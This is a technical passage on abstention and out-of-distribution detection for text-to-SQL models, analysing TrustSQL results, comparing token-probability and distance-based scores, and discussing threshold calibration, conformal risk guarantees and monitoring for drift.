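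RMD also needs a background corpus, and the researchers used TriageSQL, a dataset of questions sorted by whether a database can answer them. This may have been a poor choice. A classifier trained on TriageSQL labelled most of TrustSQL's answerable questions as small talk, because the answerable questions and the small talk are written in a similar conversational style. If the answerable questions do resemble part of the background corpus, RMD rates them as more out-of-distribution than it should.

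### The reliability score

TrustSQL grades whole systems with a reliability score, which depends on a penalty $c$ for each harmful answer:

| Question | System's response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | correct query | 1 |
| Answerable | abstains | 0 |
| Answerable | wrong query | $-c$ |
| Unanswerable | abstains | 1 |
| Unanswerable | any query | $-c$ |

The reliability score is the average number of points per question, written as a percentage. Suppose a system gets 100 answerable questions, of which it answers 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and 100 unanswerable ones, of which it refuses 90. With no penalty, it scores (70 + 90)/200 = 80%. With a penalty of 10, it loses 200 points for its 10 wrong answers and its 10 answers to unanswerable questions, and the score falls to −20%.

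A system that refuses every question scores about 50% at any penalty, because half the questions are unanswerable. To beat that score with a penalty of 10, a system needs more than ten correct answers for every wrong query on an answerable question, and more than eleven for every unanswerable question it tries to answer.

### The results with a penalty of 10

These are the reliability scores for T5-large on the full test sets:

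| Score used to abstain | Spider | ATIS | Advising | EHRSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 19.3 | −53.7 | −27.5 | 22.9 |
| Minimum top-token probability | −44.8 | −17.1 | −46.1 | 8.8 |
| MD | 27.4 | −311.3 | −335.4 | −389.6 |
| RMD | −82.2 | −311.2 | −356.9 | −473.0 |
| *Refusing everything* | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The token scores did far better than MD and RMD on the three single-database datasets. MD was best on Spider, and RMD beat MD only on ATIS, by a trivial 0.1. None of the four scores did better than refusing every question.

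The ranking depends on the penalty and the mix of questions. With no penalty and one unanswerable question in five, all four methods scored between 64% and 65% on ATIS. On Advising, MD led with 66.4%, against 58.7% for maximum entropy.

### Separating the two kinds of mistake

A single reliability score cannot show whether a system failed on unanswerable questions or wrote wrong queries for answerable ones. But Lee and colleagues also report scores for the answerable questions alone, and the two rates follow from these. Let $a$ be the share of answerable questions answered correctly, $e$ the share answered wrongly, and $r$ the share of unanswerable questions refused. With equal numbers of both,

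$$\phi_0^{\text{all}} = \frac{a+r}{2} \qquad \phi_0^{\text{ans}} = a \qquad \phi_{10}^{\text{ans}} = a - 10e$$

where $\phi_c$ is the reliability score at penalty $c$. Therefore

$$r = 2\phi_0^{\text{all}} - \phi_0^{\text{ans}} \qquad\qquad e = \frac{\phi_0^{\text{ans}} - \phi_{10}^{\text{ans}}}{10}$$

For maximum entropy on ATIS, $r$ = 2 × 74.5 − 58.0 = 91.0% and $e$ = (58.0 + 108.0)/10 = 16.6%. The rates below are calculated from the published tables in this way, with a small adjustment for Spider's slightly unequal halves:

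| Dataset | Score | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, answered wrongly | Answerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Maximum entropy | 97% | 5% | 78% |
| | Minimum top-token probability | 92% | 13% | 64% |
| | MD | 96% | 1% | 97% |
| | RMD | 91% | 18% | 65% |
| ATIS | Maximum entropy | 91% | 17% | 25% |
| | Minimum top-token probability | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| | MD | 57% | 32% | 2% |
| | RMD | 57% | 32% | 2% |
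| Advising | Maximum entropy | 86% | 5% | 42% |
| | Minimum top-token probability | 83% | 6% | 38% |
| | MD | 48% | 27% | 2% |
| | RMD | 44% | 27% | 2% |
| EHRSQL | Maximum entropy | 94% | 5% | 36% |
| | Minimum top-token probability | 91% | 5% | 29% |
| | MD | 28% | 17% | 3% |
| | RMD | 13% | 17% | 0.1% |

The last column explains much of the ranking. On the three single-database datasets, the distances refused hardly any answerable questions, while the token scores refused between a quarter and two fifths. RMD refused only one of the 934 answerable questions on EHRSQL. The researchers set a separate threshold for each method, using the model's right and wrong queries on answerable validation questions. The distance thresholds turned out very lenient, so the comparison is between strict token detectors and lenient distance detectors. With a stricter threshold, MD would have caught more unanswerable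 questions, but the published figures don't show how many answerable ones it would also have refused.

On ATIS, MD may be a good detector of unanswerable questions, since it refused 57% of them and only 2% of the answerable ones. Maximum entropy refused 91% of the unanswerable questions and 25% of the answerable ones. Without results at matching thresholds, it is unclear which method ranks the questions better.

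MD did relatively well on Spider because it refused nearly everything. At this threshold, it refused 97% of answerable questions and 96% of unanswerable ones, so it did not distinguish between them. This is probably because T5 reads the question together with the schema, and every Spider test database is new, so every input looks unfamiliar whether or not the database can answer the question.

One method in the benchmark allows a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues used examples from TriageSQL to train a random forest, a standard classifier, to recognize unanswerable questions using only counts of words and word pairs. On EHRSQL, it reduced the share of answerable questions answered correctly by 2.5 percentage points and refused 54% of unanswerable questions. MD, which measures distance on hidden states, reduced that share by a similar 2.1 points but refused only 28% of unanswerable questions.

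### Which unanswerable questions slipped through

The researchers also report the share of each kind of unanswerable question that each method refused. These are the results for EHRSQL:

| Kind of question | Maximum entropy | Minimum top-token probability | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar column | 89.2% | 86.5% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Related column | 90.5% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated column | 97.9% | 95.7% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
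| Beyond SQL | 94.8% | 90.6% | 37.7% | 16.8% |
| Out of domain | 97.8% | 96.7% | 79.1% | 44.5% |

Even with its lenient threshold, MD caught most of the out-of-domain questions, but it missed more than 90% of the questions about missing columns. A question about a missing column can be worded almost exactly like one about an existing column, so their hidden states may be nearly the same. The token scores can still catch the question about the missing column when the model has to name a column.

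The far shift was not always the easiest for the token scores to detect. On Advising, maximum entropy rejected 94% of questions about unrelated columns but only 76% of out-of-domain questions. A model can still produce a confident query for a question with no connection to the database. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues sampled 100 queries from ChatGPT for each EHRSQL question and abstained unless all of them agreed. All 100 agreed for "How much does a boat survey cost?", because the model consistently mapped the question to the hospital's table of costs.

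### Wrong queries for ordinary questions

T5-large answered 33% of the answerable ATIS questions wrongly without abstention and 32% with MD, so MD filtered out almost none of its mistakes. On EHRSQL, RMD removed no wrong queries.

Many of these mistakes were on questions that needed a new SQL structure. For ATIS questions of medium difficulty, T5-large's accuracy was 87% if the structure had appeared in training and 17% if it had not. A question's wording may not reveal that its query has a new structure, so a distance computed on the input can easily miss this, whereas the token probabilities are at least computed while the model writes the query.

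The token scores were better here but far from reliable. On those same medium-difficulty questions with new structures, the system gave a correct query or a justified refusal in 47.5% of cases with minimum top-token probability, 42.4% with maximum entropy and 18.6% with MD. Somov and Tutubalina also found that maximum entropy performs poorly on new query structures.

### A larger model changes the reasons

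In the later version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B separately on each dataset. With a penalty of 10, the token methods again mostly scored highest, and RMD scored lower than MD on all four datasets. On Spider, MD answered only one question and scored 50.1%, just above the score for refusing every question. The text of this version swaps the labels of the two token methods, so its tables are more reliable.

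The same calculation gives these rates for the larger model:

| Score | ATIS: unanswerable, refused | ATIS: answerable, answered wrongly | EHRSQL: unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 95.9% | 7.4% | 93.0% |
| MD | 99.5% | 14.9% | 93.8% |
| RMD | 99.8% | 24.0% | 66.3% |

The distances missed more than two fifths of the unanswerable ATIS questions with T5-large but caught nearly all of them with T5-3B, more than maximum entropy did. With T5-3B they still scored lower than entropy, because they let through more wrong SQL for answerable questions. On the full test set, under a penalty of 10, MD gained about 20 points over entropy by refusing an extra 3.6% of the unanswerable questions, but lost about 37 by answering an extra 7.5% of the answerable questions incorrectly.

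On Advising, the distances made the opposite error, missing about half of the unanswerable questions. On EHRSQL, MD's refusal rate rose from 28% with the smaller model to 94% with the larger one, while maximum entropy's rate barely changed. Both the model and the thresholds differ, so it is unclear how much of the change reflects better hidden states.

In both versions, the token scores gave better text-to-SQL systems under a heavy penalty. These results do not establish that token scores detect OOD questions better, and the ATIS results with T5-3B suggest that they detect them worse on that dataset. A designer could use a distance to screen questions and a token score to check the resulting queries, but Lee and colleagues did not test this combination.

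### Agreement between sampled queries

The best method in the earlier version used none of the four scores. It sampled five queries from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and answered only if all five agreed. With a penalty of 10, it scored between 39.0% and 49.8% on the four datasets, which is below the score for refusing every question. With 50 samples, it scored between 50.6% and 60.4%, above that baseline, but it had to generate ten times as many queries. On Spider, it beat the baseline by answering only about seven of the 527 answerable questions and making no mistakes.

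Part of this advantage may come from the model, since ChatGPT wrote better queries than T5-large on all four datasets. Entezari Maleki and colleagues compared the two approaches within the same models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-6.7B. Confidence based on token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect queries better than agreement between samples did, especially after they adjusted it for SQL syntax. They did not test distances or unanswerable questions.

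### Newer models and trained detectors

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a hospital-records competition that reused TrustSQL's reliability score and its unanswerable EHRSQL questions. One team fine-tuned ChatGPT and abstained when the log-probability of its output was too low. With a penalty of 10, the team scored 74.2%. Refusing every question would have scored 20%, the share of questions that were unanswerable. The published scores imply that the team's system gave nine harmful answers in 1,167 questions.

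This result for token probabilities is much better than any in TrustSQL, but the task was also easier because the validation set contained unanswerable questions like those in the test set. The team chose its threshold using the proportion of unanswerable questions in the validation set. The overview describes no distance-based method among the eight entries, so it adds no comparison with MD or RMD.

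Later surveys suggest that text-to-SQL research has mostly moved to other methods. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) sorts confidence estimates into three families, based on agreement between samples, token probabilities, and query results. The overview of the field in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) includes one method that uses hidden states, but that method trains classifiers on them instead of measuring distances.

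That method comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to list the tables and columns a query will need, which is an earlier step of the task. The model's token probabilities were concentrated near 1 whether its choices were right or wrong, so they conclude that methods based on low token probabilities are useless for this step.

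The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Probabilities can all be high and still rank inputs well, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with random noise. A plot of the probabilities shows that a threshold such as 0.9 would catch few mistakes, but it doesn't show whether correct choices tend to get slightly higher probabilities than wrong ones, such as 0.9999 rather than 0.99.

Another of their findings supports scoring the worst token. In more than 90% of the wrong lists, the model went wrong at only one or two tokens, and if someone corrected those tokens, it completed the rest of the list correctly.

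To find these tokens, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states, using examples labelled as right or wrong. On the BIRD benchmark, the classifiers for table names had an average AUROC of 0.97. The full system combined the five best layers and abstained on about 32% of questions. When it answered, its list of tables was exactly right 98.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the model without abstention.

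Hidden states can therefore contain clear evidence of a mistake in text-to-SQL, but extracting it this way requires labelled mistakes, which MD and RMD do not need. Chen and colleagues also assume that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, an assumption that TrustSQL's unanswerable questions violate by design.

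## Setting the threshold

The four scores rank inputs, but an operator still has to choose the threshold at which the system abstains. In the later version of TrustSQL, the same rule for setting that threshold caused the MD-based system to refuse 11% of the answerable university-course questions but 54% of the answerable hospital questions.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 50 then flags different inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that a perfect AUROC only means that at least one threshold makes no mistakes. If a detector scores all ID inputs below 0.1 and all OOD inputs above 0.9, its AUROC is 1 and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works. The AUROC is also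 1 when the ID scores are just below 0.5 and the OOD scores just above it, but a small error in placing the threshold could then let through many OOD inputs.

Some error rates also hide the difficulty of setting a threshold. Arora and colleagues' FAR95 is measured at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so the threshold differs for each OOD dataset. A deployed system has to use the same threshold for every input.

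None of the four scores has a natural cut-off. Maximum entropy tends to rise with the length of the output. MD grows with the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 for the BBC summarizer and 512 for the translation model. If the vectors were Gaussian, a threshold of 700 would flag nearly every BBC article but almost no ordinary sentence given to the translation model. Zero is not a natural boundary for RMD, because the formula leaves out a constant that can move the boundary by hundreds. The minimum top-token probability lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability that the output is right. If a 20-token query has a top-token probability of 0.95 at every step, the minimum is 0.95, while the probability of the whole query is 0.36.

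### A quantile of held-out ID scores

The simplest method needs only ID inputs. The operator scores a sample of them that the model did not train on and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5% of future ID inputs should then score above it. The sample must also be separate from the data used to fit MD, because new inputs score higher than the inputs used in the fit.

The achieved rate differs from the target because the sample is finite. For a target rate $a$ and $n$ examples, the standard error is approximately

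$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At a 5% target false-positive rate, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 500 in-distribution examples and 3 points with 50. With 50 examples, the threshold depends on the two or three most unusual ones. These estimates assume that the examples are independent. Five hundred questions that paraphrase 50 templates contain less information than 500 unrelated questions.

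In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds work on new data. They trained a small network on a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem would be correct, then set the threshold at a quantile of the network's predictions on held-out problems. On new problems, the abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

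The held-out and new problems came from the same dataset, so this result mainly concerns sampling error. In another test, the network was trained on school-level problems and still ranked answers to competition problems well, but the threshold may not transfer even when the ranking does. One of the models solved 87% of the school problems and 16% of the competition problems, so a cut-off that rejects a tenth of the answers to school problems would probably reject far more of the answers to competition problems.

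A quantile of ID scores also says nothing about how many OOD inputs get through. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed this with two detectors for a classifier of small photographs, CIFAR-10. ODIN uses the classifier's top probability, and SNGP uses a network designed to preserve the distances between inputs. The table gives the results for a threshold that flags 5% of ID images and for one tuned on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things:

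| Detector | Threshold set on | ID images flagged | Missed: Tiny ImageNet | Missed: LSUN | Missed: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | ID images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | ID images | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, ODIN missed 4.3% of one OOD dataset and 50.9% of another, which contained house numbers. The operator couldn't have predicted this difference from the ID scores or from the other detector, SNGP, which detected the house numbers easily.

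### Tuning on known OOD examples

An operator who has some OOD examples can choose a threshold that separates them from ID inputs. In the table, tuning the threshold on CIFAR-100 reduced misses on every other dataset but raised false alarms from 5% to between 16% and 20%. CIFAR-100 is hard to tell from CIFAR-10, so the threshold had to be strict.

An easy set of examples has the opposite effect. Suppose ID scores have a mean of 0, far shifts a mean of 6 and near shifts a mean of 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. If the operator tunes on the far shifts, the best threshold is 3, which misses 0.1% of the far shifts but 84% of the near ones. Tuning on the near shifts gives a threshold of 1, which catches nearly all the far shifts but flags 16% of ID inputs.

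Another option is to make artificial OOD examples. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) discusses two kinds from image research: random noise, and ID images with small changes designed to mislead the model. Earlier work left open how much noise or change to add. The same problem arises with text. An operator could shuffle the words of ID inputs, but heavy shuffling would produce a far shift that is easy to detect, and a threshold set on those examples would be lenient.

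### TrustSQL's rule

In the later version of TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for all four scores with the same rule:

1. Give +1 to each validation question for which the model wrote a correct query, and −1 to each for which it wrote a wrong one. Any query for an unanswerable question counts as wrong.
2. Sort the questions from most to least confident. For maximum entropy, for example, the lowest value comes first.
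3. Add up the points in that order, and put the threshold where the running total stops increasing.
4. Apply this threshold to the test set.

Suppose the queries for ten validation questions, ranked from most to least confident, were right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. Adding one for each right query and subtracting one for each wrong query gives running totals of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2. The total peaks at the sixth question, so the system would answer whenever its confidence is at least as high as it was for that question. It is unclear from the description whether the dip after the third question should already count as the end of the increase.

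The running total rises as long as more than half of the queries at that level of confidence are right, which explains some of the odd thresholds in the benchmark. The 3-billion-parameter T5 model wrote correct queries for 87% of the answerable hospital questions, so with a score that has little to do with correctness, the total keeps rising almost to the end and the threshold lets nearly everything through. With RMD, the threshold let through 923 of the 934 answerable questions.

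Because only 51% of the model's queries on Spider were right, the running total behaves like a random walk when the score is uninformative, and its peak can fall almost anywhere. With thresholds set by the same rule on the same validation questions, the model answered one of the 527 answerable test questions using MD and 364 using RMD. Spider's validation and test questions also use different databases, so the distances may have shifted between the two sets.

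The validation set contained no unanswerable questions, so the rule could not take them into account. On the hospital questions, maximum entropy let the model answer 752 answerable questions, and 3.6% of the resulting queries were wrong. It also let the model answer 65 unanswerable ones, which raised the share of wrong queries to 11.3%.

### Clustering, and three thresholds for one model

In the University of Cape Town thesis *Towards Answering Unanswerable Questions*, Alexander (2025) used K-means clustering to set a threshold on maximum entropy. K-means divides the scores into two groups so that each score lies close to its own group's average. The threshold is halfway between the highest score in the lower group and the lowest score in the upper one. For a T5 model fine-tuned on hospital questions, this gave a threshold of 1.32 nats.

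Alexander also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around one group of examples, and got 0.05. A third threshold, 0.15, was the 67th percentile from the *EHRSQL* experiments. The "newly answerable" questions in the table are ones that the original databases could not answer until Alexander added tables or medical synonyms:

| Threshold | Answerable, accepted | Newly answerable, accepted | Unanswerable, refused |
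|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 50% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.32 | 99% | 94% | 21% |

All three rows use the same model and score, so they show a single trade-off at three thresholds. Alexander prefers 1.32 and says its refusal rate is low because many of the "unanswerable" questions had become answerable. That may be right, but K-means doesn't use any information about which questions are answerable. If the lower group averages 0.1 and the upper group 2.5, the boundary falls near 1.3, whether or not the wrong queries lie above it. K-means also splits the inputs into two groups when all of them are in-distribution.

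The threshold of 0.15 did not transfer well to Alexander's model. In the original experiments, it reduced the share of answerable questions answered correctly by only about 4 percentage points. Alexander's model was also a T5 fine-tuned on questions about the same two databases, but at this threshold it refused 29% of answerable questions.

### Thresholds from costs

If the operator knows how bad a wrong answer is, the threshold can follow from the costs. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth it when

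$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 10, the system should answer only if the probability of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. With a penalty of 1, the cut-off is 50%.

TrustSQL's rule gives right and wrong queries equal weight, so it sets the threshold for a penalty of 1, but the benchmark grades systems with a penalty of 10. With maximum entropy, between 55% and 89% of the queries that the 3-billion-parameter model returned were correct, depending on the dataset. These figures are all below 91%, which helps explain why none of the systems beat refusing every question. Giving wrong queries −10 instead of −1 in the rule's first step would match the rule to the penalty, although the validation set would still lack unanswerable questions.

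Abstaining can also have value, for example if a person or a stronger model takes over. Davidov and colleagues give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and abstention a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The best rule is to abstain when the probability of a right answer is below that reward. If passing a question to an expert earns 0.7 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 70%.

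The system applies this rule at every token, so it can abandon an answer partway through. Maximum entropy also allows this. The maximum so far cannot fall as more tokens are added, so the system can stop writing once a single token crosses the threshold.

Cost-based rules require a calibrated probability, and none of the four scores is one. An MD of 1,300, for example, doesn't correspond to a particular probability that the output is correct. An operator can collect outputs with known correctness and fit a curve that maps the score to the share of correct outputs. But the curve may not hold on other data, as Somov and Tutubalina found with maximum entropy on new databases. A quantile threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking, but it cannot take costs into account.

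### When OOD inputs are rare

The value of a flag depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 90% of those and flags 5% of normal inputs. It then flags 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Of the 585 flags, only 90 are right, or 15%. The same detector looks far better when OOD inputs are common:

| OOD share of inputs | OOD inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Flags that are right |
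|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row because neither depends on the share of OOD inputs. Test sets for OOD detection often have a very high share, such as one half in TrustSQL. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no loss in detection, for half of the flagged inputs to be OOD.

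A detector whose flags are mostly false can still be worth using if errors carry a large penalty. In the 1% row with a penalty of 10, if the model answers every normal input correctly and every OOD input incorrectly, abstaining on the flagged inputs gives up 495 points from normal inputs and avoids 900 points of penalties. If the model would instead answer half of the OOD inputs correctly, abstaining avoids only 450 points of penalties and gives up 540 points from right answers. Using the detector then lowers the total score, even though it identifies OOD inputs as well as before.

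### Conformal guarantees about false alarms

Conformal methods choose a threshold from a calibration set and prove a bound on some error rate. Different methods bound different rates:

| Method | What it bounds | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal quantile | share of ID inputs flagged | ID inputs, no labels |
| Conformal risk control | share of all questions that get a wrong answer | questions with answers marked right or wrong |
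| Confidence-bound calibration | share of returned answers that are wrong | questions with answers marked right or wrong |

None of them bounds the share of OOD inputs that the system misses.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* uses the conformal quantile. With $n$ calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

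$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

For 500 inputs and a target of 5%, $k$ is 476. If no two scores are equal, the probability that the system accepts a new input is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, here between 95.0% and 95.2%. The proof doesn't require the scores to be Gaussian or useful for detection, so it applies to both entropy and MD.

The guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. In practice, both must come from the same source. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With a particular set of 500, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3% and 7%. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

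The same paper derives a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers the system returns. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the calibration questions, and the system answers 80% of all questions and keeps 90% of the right answers. The bound is then about 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 67%. The operator cannot set this figure directly, because it depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The derivation also treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, which is risky with a small sample.

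### Guarantees about wrong answers

If a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions and 80 of its answers are wrong, its marginal risk is 8% (wrong answers as a share of all questions) and its selective risk is 20% (wrong answers as a share of answers returned). A user who sees only the answers cares more about the selective risk. A system can lower its marginal risk just by answering fewer questions.

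Conformal risk control bounds the marginal risk. The operator marks the model's answer to each calibration question as right or wrong and chooses the most lenient threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of all calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. With 254 questions and a target of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

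*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a method that bounds the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. The operator fixes a list of $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results. For each candidate, CIC counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is below the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selective risk then stays below the target, provided that new questions resemble the calibration questions.

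The simplest version of the bound adds a margin to the observed error rate $\hat{r}$ among $m$ accepted answers:

$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Suppose 12 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, which is 3%. With $K$ = 20 candidates and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 8.7 points, so the bound is 11.7% and the candidate fails a 10% target. An exact binomial bound on the same data is about 6%, so the candidate would pass. If no candidate passes, CIC reports that the target is unattainable. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and leaves out $K$, so the guarantee they prove does not apply to it.

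Even if the score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, the system has to refuse some questions when the model's error rate is above the target for answered questions. If 30% of the model's answers are wrong and the target is 10%, the system must refuse at least 22.2% of questions. Refusing 22.2 wrong answers out of every 100 leaves 7.8 wrong answers among 77.8, which is 10%.

### A guarantee depends on its labels

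These guarantees apply only to "wrong" as the operator defined it when marking the calibration answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested how much this definition matters in text-to-SQL. They gave four specialist models 508 questions and sampled 50 queries per question from each model. They measured the system's confidence as the share of queries that returned the same result, and set its threshold by conformal risk control with a target of 10%.

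Benchmarks usually count a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. But queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. For example, a count of all patients equals a count of this year's patients if the test database contains only this year's. Liu, Qiao and colleagues therefore also compared the queries on many versions of each database. Under the usual labels, the marginal risk on new questions was between 9.5% and 10.0%, as promised. Under the stricter labels, the same systems with the same thresholds had a risk between 13.0% and 20.0%.

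The stricter labels also disagreed with expert judgment. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models without seeing either set of labels. They marked as wrong about 16% of the answers that the stricter test accepted and 37% of those it rejected. By the experts' labels, the thresholds set for a 10% risk had risks of 20.0% and 17.2%. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but the labels did not measure whether the query answered the question.

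Liu, Qiao and colleagues repeated the test with five other scores, two of which used only the models' token probabilities. The usual labels still understated the risk for all five.

They also calibrated on 9 databases and tested on 10 others, where the guarantee does not apply. Under the usual labels, the average risk stayed between 8.9% and 11.0%. This is encouraging, but the shift was probably mild, since all the databases came from one benchmark and had similar questions. The result provides little evidence about questions that no database can answer.

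### What changes break a fixed threshold

A threshold can stop working when either the inputs or the system changes. MD is especially sensitive to small changes in the inputs because it adds up so many dimensions. Suppose the hidden states have 1,000 dimensions and follow the Gaussian model. The threshold for 5% false alarms is then about 1,075, only 7.5% above the average score of 1,000. If slightly more varied inputs raise the variance by 5% in every direction, the false-alarm rate rises to about 30%. If the variance falls by 5%, the rate drops to about 0.2%, but more OOD inputs may go undetected. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, so these figures will not apply exactly, but a small and harmless change in the inputs can still have a large effect on the false-alarm rate.

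Retuning the model changes its hidden states and token probabilities. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) reports that scores on ID data shifted significantly between training runs. It recommends training five times, setting a threshold for each run on ID data, and taking a majority vote. An operator who retunes a model only once still needs to recompute the threshold. MD and RMD also need new means and covariance matrices, because the new model's hidden states are not comparable with the old model's means.

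Changing the prompt can have the same effect, even if the model does not change. Suppose an operator adds a 50-token instruction to inputs of 100 tokens and averages the hidden states over all 150. Even if the hidden states of the original tokens stayed the same, a third of every average would now come from the instruction. This moves all the vectors in the same direction and reduces the variation between them. If the training vectors hardly varied in that direction, the old MD formula could flag every input.

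Entropy also depends on the prompt. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models questions about particular documents and general-knowledge questions. The entropy of the first answer token clearly separated the two kinds of question only when a document was in the prompt, so a threshold set with the document present would be useless without it.

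Zheng and colleagues use such a threshold in a setting where it works. They train a small add-on for each document, and the system switches it off if the entropy of the first token is too high. The smaller model answered 37.3% of general-knowledge questions correctly with the add-on always active, 45.6% with the threshold and 47.8% with no add-on.

### Monitoring the threshold

The easiest quantity to monitor is the share of inputs the system flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a system that receives 2,000 ID inputs a day should flag about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. A day with 130 flags is therefore worth investigating. So is a sudden drop, because the threshold may have become too lenient.

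A change in the flag rate can come from the inputs or the system. To tell which, an operator can keep a few hundred ID inputs and rescore them after every change to the model, prompt or software. If their scores change, the system has changed and the threshold needs recalibrating. If only the scores of new inputs change, the inputs have changed. Comparing the whole distribution of scores with the original one can also reveal a shift before many inputs cross the threshold.

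Some OOD inputs get normal scores, so someone has to check a random sample of the accepted outputs to estimate how many wrong answers get through. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

Recalibrating automatically on recent inputs is risky because some of those inputs may be OOD. Suppose 10% of recent inputs are OOD and have the highest scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile of all recent scores would then fall in the middle of the OOD group and accept half of it. The operator needs to remove OOD inputs from the sample before setting a new threshold. Removing only the inputs that the old threshold flagged is not enough, because the sample would still contain the OOD inputs it missed.
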